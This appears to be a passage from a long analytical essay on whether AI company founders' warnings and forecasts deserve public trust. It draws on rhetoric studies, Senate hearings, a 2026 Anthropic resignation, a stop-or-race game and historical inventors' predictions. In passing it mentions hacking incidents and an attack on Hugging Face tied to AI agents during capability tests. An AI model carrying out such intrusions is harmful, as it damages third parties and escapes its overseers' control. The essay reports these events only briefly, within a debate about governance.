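If the founders' authority over social questions doesn't come from their technical knowledge, critics need to explain where it does come from. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, argues that founders create it partly by writing essays about the future. The argument uses the scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim's idea of a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared and publicly promoted vision of a desirable future that institutions support and that people expect science and technology to make possible. The American government's "Atoms for Peace" programme promoted such a vision for nuclear power. People who accept a vision like this also accept roles within it, because if nuclear power is the future, the people who run reactors should lead the way. Once the vision is widely accepted, people stop seeing that future as one option among several. Barkett worries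 that companies, unlike governments, don't answer to voters for the futures they promote.

Barkett compared Altman's "The Intelligence Age" with Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" and found four moves in both.

Founders exempt themselves from their own criticism when they criticise prophets and then prophesy. Amodei writes that he is often "turned off" by AI leaders who sound like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", and he worries about looking like a propagandist. He then describes the defeat of most diseases, a doubled human lifespan and an "eternal 1991", in which liberal democracy has won for good. Altman does something similar in a single sentence, where he admits that AI "will not be an entirely positive story" and moves straight on to its "tremendous" upside.

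Barkett uses the term "teleological naturalization" for writing that presents AGI as the natural next stage of history, when it is really the result of decisions by particular companies and investors. Altman traces history from the Stone Age to the Agricultural Age to the Industrial Age, and says that the path to the next age "is paved with compute, energy, and human will". He sums up decades of competing research programmes and enormous investments as "deep learning worked". Amodei writes that democracy and the rule of law are "where humanity was already headed", and that AI can get us there sooner. Anyone who objects to building AGI then seems to be objecting to history or, in Amodei's version, to moral progress.

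Both men also admit problems without becoming less optimistic, a pattern Barkett calls qualified acknowledgment. Altman grants that AI will change jobs but has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do", and points out that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Amodei spends much longer on the obstacles, listing five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the physical world and the need for data. He still guesses that AI could speed up biological discovery at least tenfold, and is even open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years.

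Barkett uses the term "implicit indispensability" for making a company seem essential to the future without mentioning that it is a company. Neither essay discusses competitors, investors or revenue, and Amodei's mentions Anthropic only twice. Both authors write "we", which sometimes means humanity and sometimes the people building AI. If cures depend on powerful AI and the author mentions no other way of getting it, readers can infer that they need the author's company. This may be why critics think the founders are claiming to be uniquely qualified, though none of them says so in those words.

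OpenAI and Anthropic compete, so they have good reason to sound different. Barkett therefore thinks the similarity comes largely from the companies' position, and only partly from their leaders' personalities or public relations. Two essays are weak evidence for that. A better test would compare them with optimistic writing about AI by people who don't run AI companies, since the same moves may be common in the genre. Kurzweil was already calling the Singularity our "destiny" in 2001, long before frontier AI developers existed.

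The charge of self-exemption is also hard to escape. If Amodei hadn't warned against grandiosity, critics could have called him grandiose, and because he did, they can call the warning part of the technique. Barkett does offer a test, which is whether a hedge narrows the claims that follow it. But Barkett also accepts that Amodei's five limits are a genuine attempt to bound his predictions, which is what a hedge should do.

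Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, provides a wider check, using 14 texts that seven AI executives and investors published between 2017 and 2025. The study labels sentences that express excessive faith in technology and sentences that push against it, gives some kinds double weight, and adjusts for the length of the text. If P is a text's total score for such faith and A its total against, then

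adherence = P − A

balance = min(P, A) / (P + A)

A text with P = 10 and A = 5 has an adherence of 5 and a balance of 0.33, where 0.5 would be perfectly even. The results depend on the weights, but they separate the two essays clearly. "The Intelligence Age" was among the most one-sided texts. "Machines of Loving Grace" expresses the same utopian hopes, but Amodei also disputes that technology inevitably drives progress and proposes non-technological remedies, so Pérez-Urbina classifies it as "Benign Techno-Optimism". This counts against Barkett's claim that the two essays have an identical ideological structure.

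The studies agree that 13 of the 14 texts contain qualified acknowledgment, in which the author admits a risk and then says something favourable about technology. The exception is the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which admits no risks. The habit is so common that readers can't infer much from it about who is sincere. It appears even in Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy, one of the texts that scored as most critical of faith in technology.

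### Inevitability in the Senate

Barkett has no evidence about whether readers believed the essays. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looks more directly at the audience by studying six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted passages from 15 hours of testimony into themes and found three beliefs that recurred among both industry witnesses and senators: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies serve American values by building it.

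The senators sometimes dropped the witnesses' caveats. Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI hoped one day to help with climate change and cancer, and added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the next hearing the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, gave "curing cancer" as an example of AI's "enormously productive uses".

Leach argues that the belief in inevitability directly affected how senators saw their role in regulating AI. William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA testified that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but when he raised the idea of pausing AI development, which some of the expert witnesses had publicly supported, he said, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the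 industry to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcers. In Leach's view, senators who believe that nobody can stop a technology don't have to do the hard work of deciding whether to slow it down.

The hearings don't show that the senators got this belief from the industry. Booker talked about the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from Dally's testimony. The largest estimate of AI's benefits, $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed an open letter calling for a pause. Leach counts ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives, but the paper lists 21 witnesses, so the industry's share would be about half. Blumenthal's gold rush comparison is about competition, and the lack of policing in that competition is a good reason to regulate it.

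Later events favor the critics on this point. Three years after Blumenthal thought a pause was out of the question, Amodei and Altman were saying that the industry had to pace itself, and Amodei was asking governments to help. Blumenthal may still be right about what governments will do. But whether or not a pause was justified in 2023, the speed of AI development depended on people's choices then too. Fisher and Severini add that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

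### Self-serving claims can be true

People who stand to gain from a warning may still be right, so the warning is worth checking. Barkett accepts this, and writes that the point is not that Altman and Amodei are wrong about AGI. Analyzing language can show how an author makes one future seem natural, but judging whether that future is likely takes other evidence, such as trends, experiments and the record of earlier forecasts.

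Critics who call the dangers imaginary also need evidence, and recent evidence has weakened their case. In May 2026 Bender described the companies' warnings as "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She thinks the warnings distract from the harm AI is already doing to workers and the environment. By September, Amodei could point to the attack on Hugging Face. One break-in doesn't show that AI could kill everyone, but it does support some of the companies' claims about AI's power. People can also distrust the companies and still believe in the danger. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article in the left-wing magazine The Nation, draws two lessons from recent reports: "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively."

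If nobody can say what AGI will do to society, the hopeful forecasts lose as much support as the frightening ones. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), an early survey of arguments against worrying about AI, lists "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry" as a common mistake. The survey is flawed, however, because it sorts the skeptics' arguments by type of mistaken thinking and so assumes from the start that they are mistakes.

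Some of the founders' predictions are harder to test than others. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, uses "deep hype" for promises about a future so distant and undefined that nobody can check them now. Altman's promise that everyone's life can one day be better than anyone's is today fits this description, but Amodei's forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs has a deadline, so it can be checked when that date arrives.

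Critics who discount warnings from people without credentials should also give weight to warnings from people who have them. Coxon may have been a junior researcher, but Ball also reports that Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "not unreasonable". Hinton won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, and left Google in 2023 so he could speak more freely about its dangers. When he signed the extinction statement that year, he was the most cited researcher in computer and cognitive science. The warnings therefore don't come only from junior staff or from people with a product to sell.

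The linguist and the science writer who call the danger a fantasy can reply that a prize for work on neural networks doesn't make Hinton an expert on how societies respond to them. That is fair, but they have no automatic authority on the subject either, so their claim also has to be judged on its evidence. Hinton himself has attributed the split between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and traced his own worry to being "mildly depressed". Other credentialed researchers have doubted that AGI was close. The AI Now Institute cites a survey from March 2025 in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it. They answered before the rapid progress of 2026, and might answer differently now.

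In *AI's existential crisis* (2026), Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute argue that the public, which funds and fuels AI, should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that warn of their own technology's existential risks. This demand doesn't depend on who has better credentials, and it becomes more urgent if the founders are right about the danger.

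## The view that the warnings are sound but the companies should not be in charge

Some people accept the founders' warnings and conclude that the founders should not make the decisions. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) proposes a camp for people who think both that AI bosses may be fooling the public and that AI may kill everyone, since the two beliefs are compatible. But people can hold this view without thinking that anyone is lying. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, and so did the Anthropic researcher whose resignation brought the view to a mass audience.

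### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after about three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. In seven posts on X, he wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade ends, and that executives express more fear in private than in public.

CTech's *Gambling with our lives* gives Coxon's explanation of why people at the AI companies carry on. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In his view, people at Anthropic understand the stakes but think nobody else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk". Coxon had moved to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety, but after a few months he decided that the public could not currently trust any company to build AI that outperforms people across a broad range of tasks.

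Much of his complaint was about who decides. He called entering the "endgame" of AI development a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (its internal chat program). He thought the Hugging Face attack had made American companies more likely to reach agreements to pace AI development, but that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities.

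Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes the rest of his post, which said that Anthropic was doing what it could but had no plan so far "to solve alignment for superintelligence". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks added that senior employees tend to be the most worried, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

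Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate with no published calculation behind it, though it is not far from the answers AI researchers have given in surveys. Even Hinton, who found the figure plausible, told the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", as Samrat X and Sharma report. The admission that Anthropic has no plan is stronger evidence than the number, because Hubinger's job is to know whether such a plan exists.

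On 13 September Amodei told CNN that he agreed with most of what Coxon had said. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) compared Coxon's posts with the essay Amodei had published the day before and found that they agreed only about the danger. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Paddo concluded that Amodei was agreeing as a way to stay in control. That conclusion is a bit unfair, since Amodei's essay also asked for government involvement and he proposed legal speed limits two months later, but paddo does identify what the two men disagree about.

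### Why this warning spread

By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", his post drew about 6 million. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. All three men said similar things, and Hinton, who had much better credentials, had said them earlier.

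Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, offers several explanations. Coxon's colleagues confirmed his account in public, which hadn't happened on this scale before. The public had also turned against the industry for other reasons. When Hinton left Google in 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and data centers weren't a political issue. In early 2026 polls began to show majority opposition to them, and by September 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing. People who were already angry about their electricity bills were probably more receptive to the claim that AI companies were reckless. The summer's hacking incidents had also provided concrete examples to support the warning.

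Lichtenberg also mentions the availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for the process by which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so we can't tell from the size of Coxon's audience whether he was right. Publicity also helped him reach that audience. Paddo notes that a Wall Street Journal story quoting Coxon came out 18 minutes before he posted.

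The confirmation by Coxon's colleagues is better evidence than the view count. It shows that Coxon described Anthropic accurately, but it shows less about whether Anthropic's staff have judged the danger correctly, because Hubinger, Marks and the others work at the same company and have presumably read much of the same research.

### What a departure can show

People who resign in protest can tell the public what their colleagues believe and what pressures they work under. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts Coxon as a credible source on what people at OpenAI and Anthropic commonly think, but rejects the forecast of extinction and says some of Coxon's claims are outside his expertise.

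Leaving also cost Coxon money, which is a reason to believe he was sincere. He told Axios that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still has a financial interest through his OpenAI equity, but a warning that led to a ban on better models would presumably hurt that investment.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) says, however, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also described "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that helped colleagues justify pushing ahead. This insider account matters for the argument about who should decide, because it suggests that fear of rivals can distort the judgement of people who understand the danger.

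Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, saying he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep the shares.

Counting departures is still a poor way to judge a company. PC Gamer quotes a joke that the AI safety resignation letter is "now a distinct literary genre", but employees who are content with their company's conduct have no reason to write one. Some people who worry about AI also join the companies. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, to help Anthropic design Claude's character. Hubinger, who thinks extinction is a serious possibility, has stayed. People who believe the warnings can disagree about whether it is better to work inside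 the companies or outside them.

### Five different remedies

Coxon wants pacing agreements and perhaps a temporary ban. Others who share his fears want quite different things.

Hinton, who has put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, has argued that companies should use far more of their computing power for safety, perhaps a third, and that governments should make them do it. Companies would still build AI under such a rule, but they could no longer decide for themselves how much safety is enough.

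Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, is most worried about AI agents that pursue goals of their own. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict things without acting in the world. It could be used to check the actions proposed by companies' AI agents. Bengio wants the research to continue, but with much of it outside the commercial race. In October 2025 he and Hinton signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

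Kokotajlo has put more weight on openness. In 2024 he and other current and former employees of AI companies asked for the right to warn the public about risks without retaliation. He has also called for companies to disclose how capable their internal models are, so that outsiders learn of a dangerous advance in time to respond.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody can build superintelligence safely with anything like current methods. When a 2023 open letter asked for a pause of at least six months, Yudkowsky replied "We need to shut it all down", as Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* reports. Both now want an international ban. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their 2025 book, they recall telling Altman and Musk, before OpenAI existed, that founding it seemed foolish. They also advised Amodei against scaling up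 AI before he joined OpenAI. They argue that executives' motives are relevant to how far to trust the executives, but not to how a smarter machine would behave.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it hardly matters who is in charge, because a public laboratory would kill everyone too. If Bengio is right, though, moving the work from Anthropic to a public laboratory might help a lot.

### From the danger to who decides

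Apart from Yudkowsky and Soares, who have a shorter route to the same conclusion, most people with this view rely on an argument like this:

1. AI developers have good evidence that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Recognising a danger takes less than controlling it. An engineer can see that a dam is cracking without knowing how to repair it.
3. By their own account, developers don't yet know how to control systems much more capable than today's.
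4. A company in a race has reasons to continue, such as revenue, investors and fear of its rivals, that would be just as strong if continuing were unsafe.
5. So a company's decision to continue is weak evidence that continuing is safe, and somebody without those reasons should have the final say.

Marks, who works at Anthropic, supports the fourth step. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Anthropic's delay to its next model showed that safety has some influence, but a company that can slow down a little for safety may still be unable to stop.

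The last step of the argument is the weakest, because showing that the companies are badly placed to decide doesn't show that anyone else would do better. Governments also race one another. According to The News International's *Dario Amodei reveals who he would trust with control over AI* (2026), Amodei was asked about handing over control and said he feared that a single government could abuse the technology. That worry is reasonable. He preferred "some kind of joint governance" by democratic governments.

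But a regulator doesn't need to know how to build AI to make a company prove its case before going further, just as drug regulators don't need to invent the drugs they approve. Karpf points out that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent for embedded evaluators are inside the banks only because the government requires it. A company that invites supervisors in voluntarily keeps the final say.

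### Why don't they stop?

The economist Dean Baker argues in *The Big Whine* (2026) that if the founders really think their AI could do something catastrophic to humanity, they should "shut the company down". He compares them to a fertilizer company that discovers its product could give millions of people cancer, warns the public, and keeps producing it "by the truckload". Baker thinks AI is much less likely to cause extinction than a nuclear war started by Donald Trump, so he is mainly questioning the founders' sincerity. Karpf made a milder version of the point when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, writing that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

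Newport, a computer scientist, proposes a much smaller step than shutting down. He wants the companies to stop strengthening agents that have hacking tools and few safeguards and run for days without supervision. He says this would have "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue", but he gives no figures, and customers may well want agents that can work alone for days. The incidents of the summer also happened during tests of the models' abilities, and without such tests a company would know less about how dangerous its models are. Still, Newport is right that a company has options between carrying on and closing.

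The developers' main reply is that closing one company wouldn't remove the danger. Amodei thinks that if a careful company left, less careful ones or authoritarian states would take its place. He also thinks that AI can be built safely and says "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

This promise is hard to assess. Amodei hasn't said what evidence would convince him, and a developer could put the risk of extinction at 10% and still believe safe AI was possible. Anthropic would also judge for itself whether the condition had been met. According to TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, in February 2026 the company abandoned a unilateral commitment in its safety policy.

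### Every competitor can say the same

Another problem with the reply about less careful rivals is that every rival can use it. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly because they didn't want Google to control AGI. Amodei and his co-founders then left OpenAI and started Anthropic to build AI more carefully. Both times, people who wanted to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands added another company to the race.

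A simple game shows how this happens. Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to stop or continue. The numbers below are invented and are each company's ratings of the possible outcomes, with A's first.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Company A would most like to build AI carefully on its own (a payoff of 4). It would rather nobody built AI (3) than have both companies race (1), and its worst outcome is leaving the field to company B (0). B has the same preferences about A. Each company does better by continuing, whether the other stops (4 rather than 3) or continues (1 rather than 0). So they race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both stopped.

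For this to happen, each company only has to believe that it is more careful than the other, even if neither is greedy or doubts the danger. At most one of them can be right, and outsiders can't tell which from the argument, since both companies make it.

The result depends heavily on how a company rates building AI alone. If both companies lowered that rating from 4 to 2, because they thought even a careful company was too likely to fail, each would stop if it was sure the other would. Outside evaluators could then solve much of the problem by checking that both had stopped. Yudkowsky and Soares would rate every outcome 0 except the one where both stop, so a company would never gain anything by continuing.

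If the number stays at 4, checking isn't enough, because each company still does better by continuing after the other has stopped. With a legal penalty of 2 points for continuing, a company that continued would get 2 if the other stopped and −1 if it didn't, compared with 3 and 0 for stopping, so both would stop. This is why a company can sincerely ask for a law that restrains it while refusing to stop alone.

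Real companies can also slow down instead of stopping, and they can respond to what their rivals do, as Anthropic did when it published its loss curve after OpenAI did. That makes cooperation easier than it is in the table, at least on steps that require little sacrifice. A national law could do more, but it wouldn't bind developers in other countries. The United States and China face much the same choice as A and B, with no government above them to impose the penalty.

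## Whether building a technology teaches you its social effects

Anyone who wants to slow AI down, or just prepare for it, needs some idea of what it will do to jobs, politics and daily life. AI founders have offered forecasts, and people listen to them mainly because they built the technology. Inventors have made predictions on the strength of having built something for at least 150 years. Philosophers and sociologists have studied when outsiders should believe such people, and forecasting researchers have scored large numbers of old predictions.

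### Choosing between experts

A layperson who hears two experts disagree can't settle the question from her own knowledge of the subject, because she doesn't have any. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five things she can look at instead:

1. The arguments each expert makes, and how each answers the other's.
2. How many other experts agree with each of them.
3. What people who are able to judge experts think of them, including their degrees and other credentials.
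4. Their interests and biases.
5. Their track records.

The founders do fairly well on arguments. A layperson usually can't check an expert's premises, but she can notice whether the expert answers objections, and Goldman treats answering them as a modest sign of expertise. Amodei's list of five limits on what intelligence can achieve deserves some credit for this reason. But chief executives get a lot of practice at answering questions, and Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers can also come from coaching and practice.

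Agreement is worth less than it seems. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he says, their agreement tells you nothing that his own opinion didn't. Goldman states the condition in terms of probability. Suppose X believes a claim H, and then Y agrees. Y's agreement is extra evidence only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

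Someone's agreement with a forecast is evidence for it only if they are more likely to agree when it is right than when it is wrong. If 80% of a founder's employees would accept his forecast of mass unemployment whether or not it was correct, their agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are. A labor economist who reached the same view from payroll records would add more, because she might have found in them that he was wrong.

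Credentials help only if the people who award them know the subject. Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for using AI to predict protein structures, which is not evidence that he understands elections. As evidence that financial interests can bias research, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The direction of bias is harder to identify in an AI founder's forecast, because a company can gain both from exaggerating its product's power and from playing down the harm.

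Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a layperson can get. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will see whether the astronomers were right. Someone who keeps getting such questions right must know something others don't. Developers can point to their early faith in the scaling trend, but that is a record on what AI can do, not on how it affects society. Predictions about society are also harder to check than predictions of eclipses, even afterwards. If half of entry-level white-collar jobs do disappear, economists will still argue about how many were lost to AI and how many to an ordinary recession.

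Goldman also argues that an expert must at least know a substantial body of truths about a subject and be able to use them to answer new questions. Nobody meets this standard for post-AGI society, because nobody has seen one. Goldman allows a weaker sense in which an expert knows the existing evidence and what the main researchers make of it. A founder could be an expert on AI's social effects in this sense, but so could a historian or a union official who has studied the same material.

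### Trespassing in other fields

Some experts don't notice when they have left their own subject. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses the title phrase for passing judgment in a field where one lacks competence, despite being competent in another. The chemist Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace, and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested these claims and found that the vitamin did neither. Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science, and vitamin manufacturers funded his side of the dispute.

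According to Ballantyne, an expert needs both enough of a field's evidence and the skill to interpret it. AI developers have some evidence about work that economists don't have, such as records of what people use their models for. But forecasting wages from those records takes a different skill from building the models.

Ballantyne uses the term "hybridized questions" for questions that need evidence or skills from several fields. To explain the extinction of the dinosaurs, for example, you need geology and climatology as well as the study of fossils. Many questions about society are also hybridized. Whether AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs depends on what the models can do, how quickly employers adopt them, and whether those employers then cut staff or expand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of the models being good enough is 90%, the chance that employers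 then adopt them in time is 50%, and the chance that they then cut staff on this scale is 50%. The chance of all three is 22.5%. A founder who knew for certain that the models would be good enough would still put the chance at only 25%, because nearly all of the doubt is about employers.

Experts can easily move from their own field into another without saying so. According to Fisher and Severini, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared in 1983 that runaway technological progress was inevitable. Ten years later he added a new reason, that superintelligent machines would be so valuable that people would do anything to build them first. He may well be right, and today's AI companies are behaving much as he expected, but this is a claim about human rivalry, and writing software doesn't teach you much about that.

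Ballantyne distinguishes between investigating a question in another field, which he thinks is often fine, and holding a confident opinion about it. Levy and Varley are more lenient in *Mind the guardrails*. They think trespassers can defend themselves more often than most philosophers admit, provided they know how and to whom to defer. Amodei came close to meeting this condition in 2024, when he asked for experts to improve on his guesses. A founder who announces how many jobs will vanish by a certain year, without engaging with labor economists, doesn't meet it.

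### Talking like an expert

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish between contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, and interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work fluently with the people who do it, without being able to do it oneself. Collins has interactional expertise in gravitational-wave physics, having spent decades talking to physicists in the field. In 2006, he and one of those physicists answered the same written questions about the subject, and nine other specialists compared the answers. Seven couldn't tell which was the physicist, and two chose Collins.

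A founder who has talked to economists for years can follow their debates and ask them good questions. That is useful, but an audience can easily mistake it for the ability to do economics. Television viewers and senators have little chance of telling the difference, since nine specialists couldn't do so in their own field.

Collins and Evans also point out that people without credentials can have contributory expertise. Their example is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in northwest England, whom the sociologist Brian Wynne studied after fallout from Chernobyl landed on their hills in 1986. Government scientists expected the radioactive caesium in the sheep to fall to safe levels within weeks, but the last restrictions on selling the sheep didn't end until 2012. The scientists had based their prediction on how caesium behaves in clay, which binds it, but the hills were mostly acid peat, where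 the grass kept taking it up. The farmers knew where their sheep grazed and could see that some of the official advice was unworkable, but the scientists largely ignored them.

The scientists knew far more about radioactivity than the farmers did, but got the practical forecast badly wrong because they didn't know the place. AI developers are in a similar position when they predict what will happen to accountants or nurses. They know the model, but other people know what the job involves beyond the tasks a model can do.

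### The certainty trough

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that the people closest to a technology can be less certain about it than people further away who rely on it. Donald MacKenzie developed the idea while studying the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. The engineers who built and tested the systems had doubts because they knew how many judgment calls lay behind the official accuracy figures. People who opposed the missiles, or who preferred bombers, also had doubts. The most certain people were those in between, who were committed to the missiles and relied on the figures but hadn't produced them. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, this middle group forms the trough in the title.

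Anthropic's safety researchers fit this pattern. Hubinger and Marks, for example, admit how limited their methods are. Investors, customers and politicians are more likely to be in the trough. Altman, whose company makes the models, expressed a hedged hope about cancer, and Senator Blumenthal made it sound more certain by citing it as an example of what AI is good for.

A chief executive is harder to classify. Amodei was a researcher for years, and now he also has to raise money and sell products. But on economics and politics, all the founders are users. When they cite an estimate of growth or job losses, they rely on other people's models and may not know how unreliable those models are.

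The makers of a technology aren't always the best judges of it. Myanna Lahsen interviewed climate modelers and the atmospheric scientists they worked with, and found that modelers were sometimes worse than some users at identifying the faults of their own models. Makers and users were also hard to separate, because work on a climate model goes on in several places. Work on a frontier AI model is spread out too, so someone who works on pretraining may have to take a colleague's word for what the safety tests found.

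### Inventors who predicted society

Thomas Edison built the first phonograph in 1877 and predicted its uses the next year in "The Phonograph and Its Future", an article for the *North American Review*. He thought its main use would be "letter-writing and other forms of dictation". He also expected people to use it for music, books for the blind, talking clocks and toys, language lessons, and recordings of relatives' voices to keep after their deaths.

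Nearly all of these things exist now, but Edison was wrong about which use would matter most. A company that leased phonographs to offices for dictation in the late 1880s went bankrupt, while coin-operated machines that played music in saloons made money. Edison's technical knowledge may have misled him. The 1878 phonograph reproduced speech better than music, and its tinfoil recordings wore out after a few playings, so dictation was a sensible guess for that machine.

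Early supporters of the telephone often made the opposite mistake. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026) describes how Alexander Graham Bell impressed the judges at the 1876 Philadelphia exhibition by transmitting Hamlet's soliloquy. Many people thought the telephone would bring concerts, news and lectures into the home. In 1893 Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in Hungary that eventually had more than six thousand subscribers. But most people wanted to talk to each other by telephone, and radio later took over the broadcasting. Both machines could carry speech and music, so engineers could not have learned from building them which one people would want for conversation and which for broadcasts.

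Some inventors expected their machines to end war. Guglielmo Marconi told *Technical World Magazine* in 1912 that wireless would make war impossible because it would make war ridiculous. The First World War began less than two years later, and both sides used wireless to direct ships and artillery.

Orville Wright explained his reasoning more clearly in a letter of June 1917. He recalled that he and his brother Wilbur had thought the airplane would make further wars practically impossible, because armies would see each other's movements from the air and nobody could win by surprise. They expected governments to understand this and not to start wars that they could win only by wearing the enemy down. The Wrights were right about reconnaissance, since by 1917 each side could watch the other from the air and neither could break through. But governments had gone to war anyway and kept fighting.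 Orville now proposed giving the Allies enough airplanes to stop the enemy's aerial reconnaissance.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener had much less reason to flatter his own invention, since he had nothing to sell. During the Second World War he worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns, and afterwards founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) he predicted that automatic factories would become common in ten to twenty years and cause so much unemployment that the depression of the 1930s would seem "a pleasant joke". He had already written to warn the president of the United Auto Workers.

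Computers began to run factories and refineries within Wiener's twenty years. But unemployment in the United States averaged less than 5% in both the 1950s and the 1960s, compared with about 25% at the worst of the depression. Companies automated more slowly than they could have, and as people got richer they bought more goods and services that required human work. Wiener understood the machines very well but was wrong about how employers and consumers would react to them, which his mathematics didn't cover. He may have been early, since AI could replace people in far more jobs than the control systems of the 1950s could. But a government that followed his timetable would have spent the 1960s preparing for a depression that didn't happen.

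### The physicists and the arms race

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard is the best example of a scientist who saw a danger early. In 1933, more than five years before anyone discovered nuclear fission, he realised that a neutron chain reaction could release enormous amounts of energy. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1939 he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb.

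In June 1945, Szilard and six other scientists from the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory sent the American government a report on what would happen after the war. James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, chaired the committee. The Franck Report argued that the United States couldn't keep its monopoly on the bomb, because scientists everywhere knew the basic physics and a country as large as the Soviet Union very likely had uranium. Other countries might need three or four years to overcome America's head start, and eight or ten to draw level. The report predicted that an arms race would begin as soon as the United States revealed the weapon, unless there was an international agreement first.

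The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, a little over four years later. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had thought it might take the Soviets 20 years. So the scientists' knowledge clearly helped, although they were also a bit lucky, because spies inside the project had shortened the Soviets' work. The political part of their forecast was fairly simple, since they only had to assume that a great power would want a weapon its rival had.

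The Franck committee's advice on preventing the arms race was more speculative. The committee wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island instead of using it on Japan without warning, hoping this would make international control possible. Five days later a panel of four other physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, reported that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. They knew at least as much about the bomb as the Franck committee. The two groups disagreed about how the Japanese and Soviet governments would react, and they couldn't settle that with physics. Oppenheimer's panel admitted that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems of atomic power.

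The government dropped the bomb on two cities, and negotiations over international control failed in 1946. The Franck committee had foreseen the arms race but couldn't prevent it, and nobody can know whether its plan would have worked.

### Asilomar

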